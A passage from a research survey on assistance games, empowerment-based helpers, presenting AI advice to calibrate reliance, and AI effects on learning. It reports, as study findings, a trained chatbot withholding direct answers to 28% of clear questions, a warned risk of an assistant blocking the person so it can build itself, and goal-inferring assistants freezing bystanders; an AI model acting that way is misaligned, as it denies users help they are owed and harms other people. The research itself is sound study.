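Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400, using the construction game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which holds air or one of nine kinds of block. Only the person sees the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. The assistant can move, place blocks, break them or do nothing, but it cannot ask questions, so it has to learn the goal by watching the person.

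Laidlaw and colleagues first held a human model fixed, a program that imitated recorded players, and looked for the assistant that worked best with it. They tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward. The assistant trained with PPO could easily build a house from a known blueprint, but it learned to do almost nothing when it didn't have the blueprint.

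They suggest two reasons. First, the reward also depends on what the human model does, so it is a very noisy signal about the assistant's own actions. Second, the assistant does not know what to build early in training, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. It mainly learns that placing blocks loses points, so it stops placing them before it has learned to predict the goal.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

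Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can calculate the result of a move. An assistant has to estimate what the person will do next and which blocks will earn points, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network with four outputs: promising actions, the reward still to come, the person's next action, and the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house. The developers can train the last output directly on the blueprints, which they have for every training game.

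To choose an action, the program builds a tree of possible futures by repeating these steps:

1. Select an action for the assistant, favouring those that look promising, have scored well so far, or have seldom come up.
2. Draw a response from the predicted probabilities of the person's actions.
3. Work out the new arrangement of blocks, and average the reward over the possible goals.
4. Continue until the tree reaches a new situation, estimate the reward still to come from there, and use the total to update the scores of the earlier actions.

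If the network estimates an 80% chance that a stone block belongs somewhere, placing one has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40%, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should leave the space empty until the person's actions provide more evidence. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the actions the search selected.

The table shows the results on new houses with the simulated human. "Human actions" counts the blocks that the simulated human placed or broke.

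| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from what the network learned, not from extra computation during the game.

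An assistant trained with an unrealistic human model may not suit real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. In ten minutes, real people built 80% of a house, while models that only maximised reward built at least 99%. The model that imitated all the recorded sessions predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built only 41%. A model that combined imitation with look-ahead search built 75%, and the best assistants were trained with models of this kind.

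Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with the expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

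The study shows that an assistance game can produce an assistant that helps real people with a large set of goals. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual ways of training assistants, because the imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test training on human approval, which they considered hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The participants also had a complete blueprint, whereas someone designing their own house might change their mind halfway through.

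### What an algorithm can guarantee

AssistanceZero's results do not guarantee performance in other games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee. In its game, the person has a new preference in each of *T* rounds. The person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but never the preference. The two start without a common language, so the person must choose actions that both earn reward and inform the assistant about the preference.

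Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward from the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight) − (total reward earned)

With α = 1, the pair would have to match the best possible partnership. The algorithms achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. At that level, total regret grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best partnership would. If the two agree in advance on a code the person can use to announce changes of plan, regret grows at about √*T*, which is the best possible rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, average regret after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

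The best pair of policies is hard to find because there are so many pairs. If there are ten possible preferences, and the person and the assistant have five actions each, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid checking them all by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that offers one response to each human action. The person chooses the item that best suits their current preference. Adding a good item helps less when the menu already has many, and efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns guarantee 63% of the optimum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most experts doubt.

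The person's algorithm makes a plan for both players and rarely changes it, while the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when its responses stop earning reward. The guarantee therefore requires the person to follow an algorithm too, and real users won't calculate a joint plan before every action. They can more easily apply the stability condition by using the same signals consistently, which makes it easier for an assistant to learn from them.

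### Rewarding a reply for the conversation that follows

In a chat, the person's and assistant's actions are messages, and the hidden goal is whatever the person is trying to get done. Developers usually train chatbots to produce replies that look good in isolation, which discourages questions, because a question does not complete any of the task. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward each reply for its estimated effect on the whole conversation:

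reward for a reply = average score of the complete conversation, over possible continuations

The score of a conversation has three parts:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + interactivity

To estimate the average, Wu and colleagues have a language model play a user with a hidden goal and continue the conversation for a few turns. They compare the finished work with a known solution, such as the answer to a maths problem. The length penalty represents the user's time, and another language model rates interactivity. The assistant learns to ask questions because asking led to better final results in the simulated conversations. Unlike AssistanceZero, it never calculates explicit probabilities for the possible goals.

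In one example, a user asks for a program to split a text file into words. The original model immediately writes one that also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, neither of which the user requested. The trained model asks about such details first. A reward for immediate helpfulness favours the first reply because it looks more complete. A reward that accounts for the next two or three turns favours the question, because the user's answer leads to a program that works.

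Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. With simulated users, the share of problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0% in programming and from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths. The similarity of documents to the intended text rose from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. These gains average 18.5% in relative terms but are small in absolute terms. Interactivity rose by 46.3%, which is less surprising because the training rewarded it directly.

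Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the instructed model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. One participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information.

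The time saved is good evidence that an assistant's questions can be worth the time they take. The evidence that the documents improved is weaker, because the participants rated their own work. How well the training works also depends on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones, and a real user may not have a definite goal to reveal.

### Helping without inferring a goal

An assistant can also help someone without estimating what they want. Clearing a path is useful to a person whichever way they plan to go. Empowerment turns this idea into an objective by measuring how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. In the usual definition, it is the mutual information between the person's actions, *A*, and a later state, *S′*:

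I(*A*; *S′*) = H(*S′*) − H(*S′* | *A*)

H(*S′*) is the uncertainty about what will happen, in bits, and H(*S′* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. The original definition uses the way of choosing actions that makes the difference between the two largest.

Someone in a room with four open doors, each leading to a different place, has an empowerment of 2 bits, because their choice determines which of four outcomes occurs. If three doors are locked, they can only leave or stay, so their empowerment falls to 1 bit. A variant called effective empowerment uses the person's actual behaviour instead of the most informative behaviour. For someone who tries the four doors at random in the room with three locked doors, it would be 0.81 bits.

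An assistance game can also give the assistant a reason to preserve options. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant learns the true goal only after a delay. Its best policy balances the reward it expects now against its ability to pursue many possible goals later. An assistant that maximises only empowerment ignores the expected reward. It might refuse to place the last block of the L because an unfinished shape leaves more options, even after the person has made their choice obvious.

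*AvE* (Du and colleagues, 2020) estimated a person's empowerment by simulating random sequences of actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) used effective empowerment, which a neural network can learn to estimate with less computation. Both papers mainly used simple grid worlds and video games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types.

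Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that begins well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reason that typing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the finished program, because anyone could have guessed it. The assistant should write the predictable code and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

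Their algorithm, Empower, takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and trains the assistant to produce the text that follows. A language model that does not know what the program is for decides how much of that text to use. It picks the longest continuation for which

−log₂(probability of the continuation) < η

where η is a threshold that the developer sets. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. Suppose the model gives the next four words or symbols probabilities of 95%, 90%, 97% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 83%, and all four have a probability of 25%, so the assistant learns to suggest three and stop. This requires no ratings from people and no tests of whether the code works.

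Uncertainty about what someone will type next is only loosely connected to empowerment, because it sets just an upper limit on how much that text can influence the rest of the program. Predictable text must therefore have little influence, but unpredictable text may also have little. For example, a programmer could call a variable almost anything without changing what the program does, and Empower would still treat the name as a decision.

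Ellis and colleagues tested Empower with 18 people, who each worked on a programming problem with two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
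| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. Most people (61%) rated its suggestions as more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that programmers prefer an assistant that interrupts less, but it does not show that they wrote better programs. The threshold for these participants was also much looser, at η = 4. By the formula, this allows continuations with a probability as low as 6%, so Empower was far from limited to completing the obvious.

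Ellis and colleagues tested the assistants with simulated programmers on 554 competition problems. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems with Empower and 7.0% with the best alternative. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. But when Qwen3-8B assisted Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a model trained on fixed-length completions. In the paper's tables, the improvement over the version trained on 20-token completions ranges from 31% to 191%, depending on the models.

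These comparisons are all between assistants, so without results for the simulated programmers working alone, they cannot show augmentation. The training programs also came from the same language models that simulated the programmers, which may have made the programmers' code easier for Empower to predict than real people's code would be.

### People the assistant is not helping

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. An assistant that reserves every good meeting room for a manager gives the manager more choice and the rest of the team less. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grid worlds where a user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals and the assistant serves only the user. They measure the harm to the bystander as

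(bystander's empowerment with an assistant that acts at random) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

Yang and colleagues generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and pursue it. A positive result means that the assistant disempowers the bystander, and the table shows how often this happened.

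| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants that inferred the user's goal also harmed bystanders, at least as often as those that maximised empowerment and significantly more often when they could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to prevent those movements.

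Some of the harm came from failing to help. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have benefited the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident. An assistant that did nothing could also be counted as disempowering the bystander, so the rates depend partly on the choice of a random assistant as the baseline. The rates also measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much.

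Ellis and colleagues discuss the danger of training an assistant to increase its own power, and argue that their method avoids this by focusing on collaboration with the user. That does not answer the objection about bystanders, because a coding assistant could make one developer more productive by suggesting changes that break the work of others who share the system.

As a possible solution, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where maximising the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant needs to know what actions are available to every bystander,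 which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

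## How can advice be given so that people follow it only when it is right?

An organisation that cannot retrain its AI can still change how it presents the AI's advice. This can affect both over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). It is fairly easy to reduce one of these but much harder to reduce both.

### Why changing trust is not enough

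The same person can follow wrong advice and reject right advice in a single session. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

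Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Trust is a general attitude that shifts with recent results, but the AI's accuracy varies from case to case, so a doctor can be too trusting after a run of good advice and too dismissive after a bad mistake. The percentages pool cases from only 20 doctors, so they also partly reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors.

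The two mistakes can also have different causes. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) says that users over-rely on the AI because they fail to notice its error, and under-rely on it because they trust their own training and colleagues. The same clinician could over-rely on the AI in unfamiliar cases and under-rely on it in familiar ones. The paper describes over-reliance as the more serious problem in patient care, because acting on a wrong answer could mean giving the wrong dose.

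To help people follow advice only when it is right, a design has to help them tell good advice from bad. A design that raises trust in all advice leads people to reject less good advice but follow more bad advice, and lowering trust does the reverse. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 of them. If a new design makes the person accept the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often on every question, they gain six correct answers and lose four. If the AI were right on only 40, they would gain four and lose six.

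### Explanations

Explanations could help people follow advice only when it is right if correct answers came with convincing reasons and wrong answers with weak ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to test this idea in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Those who passed a screening test either judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions.

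Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument that the researchers wrote or adapted from a study guide.

On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words its answer was based on. On all three tasks, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the AI's answer and confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help. In the re-analysis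 by Berger and colleagues, feedback was associated with better results from explanations. But participants here learned the correct answer after every case, so explanations may add nothing even with feedback.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design that showed arguments for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low, and only for the AI's answer when its confidence was high. People became less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but their accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI's answer does not help people much if they cannot work out the right one. Users still liked the design. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version of it with explanations written by a researcher found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to which design leads to better decisions.

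Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes people as weighing the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. Highlighting a few words in a review saves little effort, because anyone checking the answer still has to read the rest.

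### Making people stop and think

A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified which ingredient to remove and was right 75% of the time.

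In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. These three designs worked about equally well. The table shows how well people found the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
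| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from the AI's mistakes, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so by a rough calculation, people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that forcing partly replaced over-reliance with under-reliance.

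Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while other people's rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

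The kind of thinking a design requires also affects how much people over-rely on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) studied 214 people using an AI that produced a plan and a draft for each writing task. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, and doing both brought no extra benefit.

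Forcing designs do not always work, so asking people to decide first is not a safe default. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In the physician trial *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who worked through a case before seeing the AI's analysis did not score significantly differently overall from those who saw it first, but those who saw it first did notably better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

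### Changing the advice to suit the user

Srinivasan and Thomason tried to correct both kinds of mistake by responding to each user's current trust. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Users had to wait 15 seconds before answering when an explanation appeared.

When trust was low, the supporting reasons cut under-reliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%. When trust was high, the counterarguments cut over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%. Always showing either kind of explanation worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A 10-second pause after the advice appeared also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but telling distrustful users that the AI was "thinking" for 10 seconds did not help.

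This is the best evidence here that one design can reduce both mistakes, but each version had only 20 or 30 users. The design also depended on people reporting their trust after every case, which few would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' behaviour instead, but none of their methods was accurate enough.

An AI can also withhold some of its advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that advised on every personal finance decision with one that advised on only some, chosen at random. Selective advice raised acceptance among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, and tended to lower it among others. The researchers suggest that people confident in their knowledge tire of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgement, while less confident people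 miss the guidance. All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the results are evidence about under-reliance but don't show whether selective advice would also lead the confident group to accept more bad advice.

### When honest confidence is hard to use

Showing the AI's confidence is a simpler way to help people judge its advice. Designers usually want this confidence to be calibrated, which means it matches how often the AI is right. If a calibrated AI gives each of 100 scans a 30% chance of cancer, about 30 of those patients have cancer.

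A calibrated AI can still mislead a sensible user. Suppose an AI gives every scan either a 30% or a 50% chance of cancer. A doctor who has also seen the patient's history is either doubtful or suspicious. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows the actual chance of cancer in each.

| | AI gives 30% | AI gives 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 25% | 10% |
| Doctor is suspicious | 35% | 90% |

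The AI is perfectly calibrated, because each column's average equals the number the AI gives. But suppose a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 20%. A doubtful doctor should then order one when the AI gives 30% but not when it gives 50%, which no reasonable doctor would guess. This could happen if many of the shadows to which the AI gives the higher number are old scars, which the doctor recognises from the patient's history.

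Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that such cases exist even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative. They propose that the AI's confidence should also be human-aligned, meaning that the true chance never falls when the AI's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. In the table, the true chance falls by 15 percentage points for the doubtful doctor.

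One solution is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The AI would then give the doubtful doctor 25% or 10%, and the suspicious doctor 35% or 90%. Either doctor could order a biopsy whenever the number was above 20%. But the system would have to ask for the doctor's opinion before giving its own, and the developer would need records of doctors' past confidence.

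Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the poorly aligned group.

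However, those groups had also seen different cards, which could explain some of the difference. A better-controlled comparison kept the cards the same and used multicalibration to adjust the AI's numbers. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people made the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess was already the best one and weak when it was not. Alignment probably matters, but improving it this way had little effect on people's guesses.

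In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (June 2026), Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues extend the argument to systems that automatically combine or divide people's and AIs' answers. They prove that common ways of combining the two can preserve the AI's calibration but generally lose the person's. One reason is that the system receives only the person's answer, such as "cat", so it treats a near-certain answer and a hesitant one alike.

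They also combined an image classifier with labels from real people. The best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined predictions. When people and the AI rely on the same features of an image, the formula that combines their judgements can count the same evidence twice. Better calibration did improve the combined predictions when a simulated person used only a patient's age, sex and the location of a skin lesion, information the AI did not have.

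Deferral leaves each party's predictions unchanged, but the rule that assigns cases has to identify those where the person is more accurate than the AI. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this can be impossible if the person relies on information that the system doesn't have. In the cancer example, a rule that doesn't take the scars into account can't reliably identify which scans to hand to the doctor. Deferral therefore moves the problem of judging when to trust the AI from the person to the system.

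The confidence an AI displays may also affect how well people judge their own chances of being right. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They were right about 70% of the time, but almost half their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate. Each person saw either its original, overly cautious probabilities, a well-calibrated version, or plain labels. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated, with about a third less calibration error. Well-calibrated probabilities may therefore not be the best way to teach people caution, although the experiment did not test whether these people then used advice more wisely.

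### Wording and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually express confidence in words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports an experiment in which people saw a question, such as what the capital of Malawi is, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". They then chose whether to use the answer, which they had not seen, or look it up later. Across languages, people responded to the wording, relying more on strong openings than on moderate or weak ones.

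Confident wording on a wrong answer encourages people to rely on it too much. But hedging every answer would lower trust in correct answers too. Hedges help people only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on correct ones.

Most chatbot answers also come with supporting detail, which works much like the explanations in older studies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both. The last two columns of the table give people's accuracy in the experiment, and what their accuracy would be if the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way.

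| Answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Yet with an AI that is right 90% of the time, explanations alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources alone, because there would be few wrong answers to catch. The best design therefore depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

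People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases that offered one, so the benefit might be larger if people clicked more often. The links in this experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of chatbots' sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations lowered trust, which suggests that at least some readers noticed when a citation did not fit.

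Explanations can also reveal a mistake by accident. Theta wrote in one answer that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictions like this. Only three explanations contained one, so the result could be partly due to those particular questions, but software that highlights contradictions would be worth testing.

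### What has worked more than once, and its cost

Cognitive forcing has the most support. It reduced over-reliance in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues, as did the timed pauses in *Adjust for Trust*, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists it among the methods with positive effects. But it takes time and can make a system feel more complicated. A radiologist who had to wait 30 seconds for advice on each of 100 scans would lose 50 minutes a day. If the system could detect when trust is high, using a 10-second pause only then would take much less time.

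Showing people arguments against the AI's answer has also reduced over-reliance in several studies, including earlier ones that Srinivasan and Thomason cite. These arguments take time to read and seem to be somewhat less effective when they appear with every case.

An AI's displayed confidence takes users almost no effort to read, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Nalisnick and colleagues describe one earlier study in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated, and another in which people tended to do better with scores that were too high or too low.

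Less evidence supports showing sources, because only the experiment by Kim and colleagues measured whether sources changed people's decisions. When the chatbot gave no explanation, sources made people spend about 11 seconds longer on each question if its answer was right and 30 seconds longer if it was wrong. People still felt more confident and rated the answers as more useful, so sources may be easier to introduce than a compulsory pause.

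## Does AI help leave people more or less able on their own?

Designers add pauses, sources and confidence levels to improve the decisions people make with an AI. To find out how the AI affects people's own ability, researchers have to test them again without it. In most of these experiments, people who could get answers from a chatbot later did worse or no better than people who had worked without one. The results are more encouraging for AI that gives hints or lessons, and for one group of call-centre workers.

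### High-school students in Turkey

In the best-known experiment, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

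The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. The control group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. The table combines the control group's average scores with the estimated effect of each chatbot.

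| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. In the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group (5.4 points out of 100), while those who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the control group. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but neither did so in the exam.

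The good result for GPT Tutor does not prove that hints protect learning, because the researchers had also given it the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither and was often wrong. Students using GPT Tutor did far better in practice, but it produced no gain in the exam. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, points out in Dolan's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (2026) that they tested only one tool, with fairly simple instructions.

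### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Much shorter exposure can have a similar effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and receive one. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. There was no penalty for giving a wrong answer or skipping a problem.

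The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading-comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final three problems, when nobody had AI.

| Experiment | Earlier practice | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | With AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Without AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2. Fractions, better design | With AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
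| | Without AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3. Reading | With AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Without AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who could not do fractions could reach three by copying the AI. Exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people using a short test given before the AI appeared. The two groups then lost similar shares, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The 6-point gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, close to the effect of GPT Base in the Turkish exam.

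In the second experiment, results also varied with how people used the AI. Of those with AI, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Because people chose for themselves how to use the AI, these results don't establish that asking for hints is harmless.

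The 12% of participants who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89% of the problems. They had practised in almost the same way as the control group, so the 12-point difference between the two groups probably reflects the kind of person who declines help. The low score of the people who asked for answers may also partly reflect the kind of person who asks for them. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems.

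### Developers, consultants and doctors

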